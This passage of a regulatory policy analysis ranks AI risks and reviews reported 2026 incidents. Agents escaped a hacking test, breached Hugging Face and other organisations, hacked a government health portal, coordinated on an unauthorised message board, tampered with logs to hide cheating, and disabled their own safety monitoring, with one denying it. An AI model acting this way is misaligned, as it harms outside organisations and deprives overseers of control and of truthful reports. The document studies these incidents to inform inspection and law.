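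Finally, some argue that governments would get more for their effort by controlling DNA synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order can check each customer's identity and compare the order with known dangerous sequences, whichever AI model the customer used. Britain's screening guidance is voluntary, however, and the physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, identifies gaps in American screening. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), controls on materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state programme. Screening for known sequences is also weaker against new designs.

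A legislature with little time for biology might well do more good by making DNA screening compulsory than by regulating AI. An AI regulator doesn't have that choice, but screening by DNA suppliers still affects how much its own work achieves. Suppose that model safeguards would stop 80 of every 100 attempts at biological misuse, and that DNA screening would independently stop 80% of the attempts it faced. Without screening, the safeguards prevent 80 attempts from succeeding. With screening, only 20 attempts would succeed even if there were no safeguards, and the safeguards prevent 16 of those. Compulsory screening would therefore be a good reason to move some staff from biology to other risks.

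### Findings that would change the priority

The most informative finding would come from repeating Active Site's trial with the models of late 2026, more participants and a group of trained biologists. If even the low end of the estimated range showed that success at least doubled for either group, regulators should prioritise biological misuse over cyber offence for the leading models, even without an attack. A confirmed attempt in which a model supplied a step the attacker could not have managed alone would justify the same change. So would evidence that a frontier developer had no working biological safeguards, though the regulator could then focus on that company.

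If a large trial of current models put the top of the range near 1 for both novices and experts, the regulator could cut back to routine checks until the next big gain in capability. A repeat of the 2025 result would not be enough, because a range that extends to 2.6 does not settle the main question. The regulator should also give closed models lower priority once an open model offers the same help.

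Until such a trial exists, the evidence supports keeping a few people on biology permanently, with outside specialists to test safeguards, but not assigning most of an office's staff to it. Checking classifiers, user screening and weight security takes little effort compared with the harm it might prevent, and an office can do it without settling whether a lack of information or a lack of skill is the real obstacle to misuse.

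## Loss of control: from laboratory warnings to incidents in 2026

In 2025 the evidence on loss of control consisted mainly of experiments and expert judgement. In June, for example, Anthropic published tests in which models from several developers, working as email agents in a fictional company, sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. Sceptics could object that the scenario left the models few other options. Regulators had no well-documented case of agents breaking into an outsider's systems without being told to. In July 2026 two developers reported such cases within ten days of each other.

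### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. It had switched off the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and searched for the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might host them. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

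METR investigated the incident and found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts belonging to customers of other services. From 13 to 19 July they attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI says its products and its customers' data were unaffected. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had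 only simulated the destructive commands it sent to cloud services.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. It connected the break-in to its agents on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and made its role public on 21 July. By then its staff had seen several signs of trouble:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What the company did |
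|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Leaders who handled the July outage still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of a shared internal system | Took the system offline, fixed flaws and resumed tests on 7 July |
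| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, one day after the tests resumed. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all known work with that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. OpenAI (2026) said it had also encrypted it and closed it to researchers.

### Three more victims at Anthropic

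OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. Within a day it had found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It tried to contact all three organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

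Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines online. The three models behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

| Model | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognised the system as real and continued every time |
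| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company | Reasoned its way back to the belief that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic asked METR to review the incidents, and promised continuous monitoring of its tests and stricter checks on its contractors.

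Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, ten million runs with the same fault would result in about 425 such break-ins.

### The Medicare portal and the weakened monitors

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed public and non-public files. The agent was carrying out a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information is believed to have been accessed (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, SBS News, 2026). Three other government systems may have been compromised, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

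The government did not hear of the breach until September. Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations that month and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Officials may also have been slow. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

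On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and said it was introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most from May or June. The company rated two of the newest "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

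On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do so, and one of them then denied having done it. OpenAI reported no harm to outsiders, who learned of the cases from its blog post. The cases matter to regulators despite the lack of damage, because a company relies on monitoring to notice the next incident.

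### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed its own development twice. In August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the models it was preparing for release. It stopped training Astra, its next model, for two weeks, and put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested new safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman said in an interview, quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

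OpenAI's second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, explains that a research model had gained limited internet access. This happened less than a month after the company announced tighter controls on its networks. Frontier training now runs with no live internet access.

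The pauses suggest OpenAI took the problem seriously, because stopping cost it money and delayed its research. But the company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. A regulator could ask what evidence OpenAI required before each restart, who assessed it, and why the controls in place after the first pause did not prevent the second.

### Warning shot, botched test or too much persistence

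OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in a personal post on the AI risk blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last warning shot we get. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that anyone who describes it as less than a misaligned AI going rogue is missing the point.

Several details support this reading. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, paused, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead. Some agents stopped working on their own problems and gathered access and passwords for the group. Others tried to tamper with logs or outputs to hide their cheating. OpenAI found that cheating and forbidden communication had increased during the main model's training, which had rewarded some of the cheating. Further training might therefore strengthen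 these habits along with the model's skill.

Others see a failure of containment. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, says the agent had "not gone rogue" but had done what OpenAI asked and cheated (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour may end up helping the company defend itself. They want investigators to examine the design of the test and managers' decisions.

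Those decisions clearly mattered. OpenAI ran the tests without monitors it already used elsewhere, and its staff let a run continue after an alert. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by up to a factor of 100.

A third explanation is that the agents were too persistent. Of ExploitGym's 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the correct answer but kept attacking because they wrongly thought the grader would also check how they had found it. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), defines specification gaming as behaviour that meets an objective through a loophole the user did not intend.

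OpenAI has suggested that over-persistence could also explain the weakened monitors, but admits it has no satisfying explanation. Persistence can explain why an agent removes an obstacle better than why it would deny having done so, although models also misreport their own work by mistake.

The three readings overlap, and OpenAI shifted from one to another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first saw mainly a security problem and later concluded that models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The readings differ more in what they predict. If poor containment was the main cause, incidents should become rare once developers repair their test environments. If the cause was the models' persistence, training them to give up on impossible tasks should help. If these are early signs of something worse, the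 behaviour should return in new forms as models improve.

The Medicare breach suggests that botched hacking tests don't explain every incident, because that agent was doing health research. The second pause shows that repairs can fail, but it is only one limited case. The evidence on whether more capable models are safer is mixed. Of the three Anthropic models, only the newest stopped, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was among OpenAI's most capable. Neither company ran a controlled comparison.

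### How much the incidents say about catastrophe

Agents have now attacked real organisations without being told to, and have worked together for days before their developer understood what was happening. It is no longer reasonable to dismiss such behaviour as a product of staged experiments. Stopping agents can also take more than one attempt. OpenAI's clean-up of 5 July failed within three days, and on 19 July a different internal model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain control of a shared system.

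The published accounts report no deaths or injuries. OpenAI describes the agents as fixed on a narrow testing goal, and Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI shut the models down within days of deciding to do so.

A catastrophe would require agents that could cause mass harm, would continue despite the harm, and could withstand their developer's efforts to stop them. The incidents provide evidence of serious ability in cyber offence, some evidence of persistence, and very little evidence that agents could survive a determined shutdown. They should raise an official's estimate of the risk, but they don't show how probable the worst outcomes are. As near misses, they justify inspections even if all three readings are partly right, because the same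 weaknesses in isolation and monitoring would matter under each.

### What inspectors could examine

The first check is whether a test environment is isolated. An inspector can't rely on the company's description, because the company may be honestly mistaken, as Anthropic was when it believed its test machines were offline. The inspector could pick 20 environments at random, including some run by contractors, and watch an engineer try to reach the internet from each. The inspector could also ask which systems separate tests share, since OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared system.

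OpenAI uses programs that check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for signs of misconduct. Before the incident, these programs covered many training runs and most use of coding agents inside the company, but not the tests that went wrong. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because investigators improved their monitoring methods using what they learned from this incident. An inspector could ask what share of all agent activity the monitors cover, then stage a harmless violation to see whether anyone responds.

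The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log every case in which agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. The log will be of little use if agents can edit it.

Inspectors should also find out who has the authority to halt a run. At OpenAI, 22 days passed between the alert of 27 June and the first steps to stop the tests. The company now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. An unannounced drill would test both claims. The drill should include the human decision to stop, since a fast shutdown system would not have helped on 27 June, when staff thought there was no need to stop.

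Agents that do ordinary work inside the company need the same attention. They may have access to source code, computing clusters and monitoring software, and Rao (2026) points out in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* that safeguards are vulnerable to the models they are meant to control. ASD's July guidance recommends giving agents the fewest permissions they need, requiring human approval for high-impact actions, and keeping thorough logs. An inspector could choose ten internal agents and ask for a list of everything each one can change. If an agent assigned to tidy up code can also switch off a monitor, the company can fix that fault the same week.

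### Why automated research raises the stakes

Developers increasingly use agents for AI research itself, including work on the code that trains, tests and monitors new models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR tracks this ability using a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The horizon on METR's largely software tasks was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase in a year. At that rate, each annual audit would examine agents that can do far longer tasks than those audited the year before.

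People will struggle to check so much work. Suppose 1,000 agents each finish a task that would take a person 27 hours. If a reviewer needs only 5% of that time to check each result, the reviews will take 1,350 hours, or a 40-hour week for about 34 people. Companies will be tempted to let models do most of the checking, but a reviewing model may share the faults of the model it reviews.

Automated research also makes it easier for faults to spread from one model to its successors, the danger Ball and Ramakrishnan described. Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face used a model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board was running. After the company cleared that board, the agents built another. Agents with a similar habit could pass it on if they designed the training or the monitors for the next model.

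METR's figures do not show that AI can run a research programme alone. Its tasks mostly involve software, and a 50% success rate is too low for much important work, although METR finds that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Automation can strengthen safety too, and OpenAI now uses its strongest models to test its containment continually. But faster research leaves less time to find a fault before it carries over to the next model. Regulators therefore have good reason to examine internal use early, starting with the developers that have handed the most research to agents. They could first ask which changes to training, testing and monitoring code an agent can make without a person's approval.

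## Where the law limits the choice: unreleased models, foreign developers and open weights

A regulator can prioritise only what its law covers. An official may consider a company's internal research agents the greatest danger, but still needs a legal duty that the company may have broken and a decision that a court will uphold. The legal basis for enforcement is least certain for unreleased models, developers based abroad, and models whose weights anyone can download.

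### When a model reaches the EU market

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, calls the AI Act "product legislation" in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The Act's duties depend mainly on a company "placing on the market" a model. Under Article 3(9), this happens when the company first makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples, which include selling access through a programming interface, uploading the model to a public repository and building it into a chatbot.

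Some models used only inside a company also count as being on the market under the EU AI Act. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that screens every answer a chatbot gives could therefore count as being on the market even if no customer uses it directly.

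Three provisions of the Act protect research. The definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in inno3's *Open source and AI*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company markets a model or puts it into service, but not testing "in real world conditions".

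### Whether the Act covers the 2026 break-ins

The OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke into other organisations during tests, and OpenAI says it never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thinks it is a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

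The Commission told Soares that the duties on an advanced model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) finds the same starting point in the Commission's guidelines. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) warns against confusing these pre-release duties with the question of whether the Act covers a model that is never released. A company that plans to sell a model may have to manage its risks during training, but that does not bring a pure research model under the Act.

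Pistillo offers another route through Article 2(1), which covers companies that put AI systems into service. Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". On this reading, a developer whose engineers in Dublin use an unreleased agent for their daily work has put it into service, and Article 2(8) would exempt only the work done before internal use began. Andrš (2026) also argues, in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, that companies cannot assume in-house models are out of scope. But the own-use argument fits the Hugging Face break-in badly, because those agents were being tested. It would fit the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring during assigned tasks much better, if the company was using them in the EU.

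A Commission official gave Euronews a narrower theory. The AI Office would not police testing itself, but the Act would become enforceable once a model escaped and affected the EU market, much as a virus might escape from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. The theory makes sense as policy, but the Act's text gives it little support. Article 3(9) depends on whether a company made a model available, and OpenAI did not offer this one to anybody. The clause on real-world testing adds little support, since the Act's definition of such testing suggests a planned trial.

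The Commission's best case is probably about risk assessment. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Both companies signed the Code of Practice, and Measures 1.2 and 4.2 of the Code commit them to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to keep developing or using the model only if they find those risks acceptable.

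But the Code fills in duties under the Act, so the Commission still needs a model that the Act covers. It may find one more easily at Anthropic, because two of the three models involved there were Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, not internal research models. At OpenAI, officials could ask which other models took part in the tests and whether the company has since sold any of them. Both companies could also argue that the break-ins happened before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, although the duties were already in force.

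Stanciuc reports that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, which were to cover whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. The outcome will matter to other developers, including Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

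### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

A developer's duty to report serious incidents does not clearly cover stolen passwords and private code. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), requires death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

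The Code is more specific, giving signatories five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. They have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The first report need contain only what the developer knows, so the developer cannot wait until it understands everything. Data on related near misses can wait for a later report. The Next Web notes that a near miss with no concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline of its own.

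Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, but its other decisions show how unclear the reporting threshold is. It filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki, although they stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. When its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, it did not file one. The Commission confirmed this to Euractiv, whose article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to be reportable.

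### Reading SB 53 against the break-in

California's law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights that causes death or injury | No reported deaths or injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but with no reported deaths or injuries |
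| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The state's Office of Emergency Services decided that the break-in did not meet the threshold, and press reports gave the test setting as one reason. But the exception for tests covers only those designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Some agents also tampered with logs or outputs to hide their cheating, so a state lawyer could argue that the fourth category applied. It would be harder to prove that the deception showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring may fit the category better, since they were doing ordinary tasks and one of them denied what it had done.

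Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener says Newsom should have accepted the stronger SB 1047 instead.

The quarterly summaries of internal-use risks that large developers must send the state may be more useful. OpenAI's staff first saw agents using a forbidden message board in late May, so its summary for April to June would show what the company told the state about internal-use risks at the time. If that summary was materially misleading, the Attorney General could sue without having to prove that a critical incident occurred.

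Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers do not have to include the underlying test data in these summaries. The law also does not define terms such as using a model "extensively", or specify which changes to an internal system require an update between reports. A developer could argue that testing a model is not "use".

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

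On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the change would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger protection against models that bypass a developer's own security controls.

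This wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents downloaded private code. It would probably leave out the German wiki, where they took nothing confidential. An agent switching off its developer's monitoring would not count as an incident either, because no outsider is involved, although the proposed security duties might help prevent it. The definition would therefore still exclude some of the near misses most useful to regulators.

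The request came ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, and no such amendment appears to have passed. Lawmakers could still add one through the ASSURE Act, which is now before the legislature.

### The wording in New York and Illinois

New York copied California's main definition of an incident, so the same break-in would probably go unreported there too. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter, but it applies only to reportable incidents. The state's registration duty does apply to a large company that only develops a frontier model there, but Kwon and Casper note that a register identifies the developers, not the systems they run internally.

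According to Zhang Ying (2026), in the Chinese legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, Illinois's law names development as a trigger more explicitly, but the main public disclosures in both California and Illinois still fall due when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. From 2028, Illinois's annual audits will get closer to unreleased models, because an auditor checking whether a company follows its framework can ask about internal use, even in a year with no reportable incident.

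### A Chinese laboratory with no local office

The AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based. Article 54 requires a non-EU company to appoint a representative in the EU before it markets a general-purpose model there. Open-source developers are exempt only if their model poses no systemic risk. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the AI Office. If a Chinese laboratory appoints nobody, the Office can still request information from it, as it has from several Chinese firms, and fine it for not replying.

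The Commission can collect the fine from assets or payments in the EU, but a Chinese court is unlikely to help enforce it. China's Data Security Law also forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, so a laboratory that wanted to cooperate might have to wait for permission.

Regulators have more leverage when they can restrict a developer's access to their market. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The AI Office could likewise turn to app stores, cloud companies and business customers in Europe, although it has fewer powers over them than over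 the developer.

The law sometimes moves the duties to a European company. If a foreign developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider, as BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains. The Office can reach this company, but the company probably cannot fix the model or explain how it was trained. Enforcement could lead a start-up in Vilnius to stop selling its product without affecting the laboratory in China that developed the model.

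An American state has less power over foreign developers. A court must first find a sufficient connection between the company and the state. Selling access to Californian customers would probably suffice, but posting weights that some Californians download might not. The Attorney General could then collect a penalty only from assets within reach of American courts. Alibaba's group revenue is well above the $500 million threshold, so it would owe the heavier duties if its models also crossed the compute threshold. A younger laboratory might fall below the revenue threshold and owe only the lighter duties, which carry no civil penalty.

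Written questions to a foreign laboratory are still worth sending because they take little effort, and a refusal to answer gives European customers a reason to be wary. A long investigation makes sense mainly where the company has customers or assets it would not want to lose.

### Why recall fails for open weights

The AI Office can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The developer of a closed model can comply by switching off access, but once the weights are public, it can only delete its own copy and ask others to do the same. For example, if people have downloaded the weights 50,000 times and delete 98% of those copies, 1,000 remain, and anyone who has one can upload the model again.

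Cloud companies and ordinary businesses would still mostly comply with a recall order, so it could end the use of an agent that accidentally damages its users' files. But people who want the model for a cyberattack or a weapon would ignore the order, so recall is weakest against the deliberate misuse that worries regulators most.

Regulators should act before a model is released. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk, so their developers must assess and reduce the risks as other developers of such models do. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* lists measures from the guidance on systemic risk, including staged access, vetting users and limits on publishing a model's parameters. Regulators could ask a developer to offer the model through its own servers for some weeks before publishing the parameters. They should also ask for tests of a version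 that specialists have fine-tuned to remove its safeguards, since any user will be able to do the same after release.

Under the Code, a developer's detailed report on a model is due when it places the model on the market. If the weights are open, a recall no longer works from that day. To get answers before release, the AI Office would have to send its questions during training, using the developer's earlier notice that the model will cross the compute threshold. If courts rejected the Commission's view that duties begin with the large training run, the Office could compel answers only after the weights were public. Its legal position is stronger here than in the Hugging Face case, because a company that plans to publish a model commercially cannot say it is only for research.

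Checks before release can burden people who pose little danger. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models with their papers on GitHub or Hugging Face may become liable under the Act. Limiting early checks to models with systemic risk would spare nearly all of them. California has no power to delay a release and can only ask whether a large developer followed its own framework when it decided to go ahead.

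### Lower the priority, use another law or change this one

A gap in the law does not make a risk smaller, so loss of control and open models should keep their place on a list of dangers. But the gap is a good reason to avoid a particular case that the regulator will probably lose. If a case about a released model has a 90% chance of surviving in court and one about a research model has 45%, winning the research case would need to bring twice the safety benefit to justify the same staff time. A defeat could also narrow the law for later cases. The Commission would do better to start with a break-in that had European victims and involved a model on sale.

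Some cases can end without a ruling on scope. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that under Article 93 the Commission can close a case by making a developer's promises binding. The AI Office already asks about the isolation of test environments, according to Constantin, and OpenAI or Anthropic might accept binding commitments on this to avoid a long investigation. A company confident of winning in court would have less reason to accept them. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could require restrictions on internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems.

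Other laws can cover harm to outsiders. American officials have used consumer protection law, and a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. In Europe, people harmed by a defective product can seek compensation under the Product Liability Directive, although Gori notes that a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of the product against its will. These laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, and they seldom let officials inspect a test environment beforehand.

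Legislators need to amend the frontier laws to cover near misses inside a laboratory. A duty to report near misses should extend to attempts to disable monitoring and to models that a developer never intends to sell. The duty need not restrict the research itself. Until the law changes, officials can ask developers for the same information informally, and should tell legislators which questions the companies refuse to answer.

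## How a regulator with limited staff could rank risks and developers

An official planning a year's inspections could compare very different jobs by estimating how much expected harm each month of staff time would prevent. For example, checking how developers vet customers who want cyber capabilities may prevent some of this year's thefts, while checking biological safeguards probably won't prevent any visible harm but could make a disaster slightly less likely.

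### A value for each file

Call each job a file, meaning a defined piece of work with staff assigned to it. Its value is

value per staff-month = annual probability × loss × share of the risk removed ÷ staff-months

The threshold for acting on a warning helps an official decide which steps are worth taking, and this formula ranks those steps. All the figures below are invented.

| File | Annual probability | Loss | Share removed | Staff-months | Value per staff-month |
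|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 0.5% | €500 billion | 5% | 10 | €12.5 million |
| Loss of control | 1% | €100 billion | 10% | 20 | €5 million |
| Cyber offence | 30% | €2 billion | 5% | 10 | €3 million |

A 0.5% annual chance of losing €500 billion is an expected loss of €2.5 billion a year. Reducing that loss by 5% prevents €125 million of expected harm, or €12.5 million for each of the ten months.

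If the chance of a biological disaster is instead 0.1% a year, the value of the biology file drops to €2.5 million per month, and biology moves from first place to last. The ranking therefore depends on the number officials know least about, because no one has good enough evidence to distinguish one disaster in 200 years from one in 1,000.

Uncertainty about the biology figure matters only if it could change the ranking. Biology ties with loss of control at 0.2% and with cyber offence at 0.12%, so an official who is confident that the true figure is above 0.2% can put biology first without settling on an exact number. An official who finds 0.5% and 0.1% equally believable should use the average, 0.3%, which gives €7.5 million and still puts biology first.

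The value of further work on a file also falls, because inspectors usually find the easiest faults early. If the value of biology work halves every ten months, it will fall to about €3.1 million after 20 months, and the next month is better spent on loss of control. So even the higher probability does not justify assigning the whole office to biology.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider a similar problem for developers deciding whether to release a model. They argue that explicit limits on risk help a company spend its safety budget consistently and make it harder for the company to rationalise a decision it has already made. But they call estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" and conclude that such estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. US aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing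 to one in a billion per flight-hour, and engineers can support that figure with decades of records, which an AI regulator doesn't have.

### What expert surveys can supply

Surveys of experts are one source of probabilities. For the broadest, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

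For each risk they knew about, the experts looked five years ahead and divided 100% probability among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage or a comparable harm to society. They did this once assuming no new safety measures and once assuming that companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for five of the 24 risks.

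| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, roughly nine times the invented figure for biology. An official cannot put this estimate into the formula because it combines cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous weapons.

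The experts may also have set their figures too high. They specialise in AI risk, some nominated themselves, and each rated only the subjects they knew, which they may find especially worrying. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but that is not close enough to rank the risks, since a fivefold change was enough to move biology from first to last.

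The practical measures cut the chance of a weapons or cyber catastrophe by more than two-fifths, but they represent the combined efforts of every company and government, so a single regulator would achieve only part of that reduction. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which measures work, so their survey is little help in estimating the share of risk that enforcement removes.

An Australian survey asked 64 experts in AI, policy, security and law about five threats to Australia. It adapted the method behind the United Kingdom's national risk assessment, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission from the charity that ran the survey, gives these results:

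| Threat | Experts who think moderate harm likely within five years | Experts who expect high impact if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that make errors or invent results | 71% | 48% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 52% | 67% |
| Agents that exceed their authority | 47% | 43% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% |

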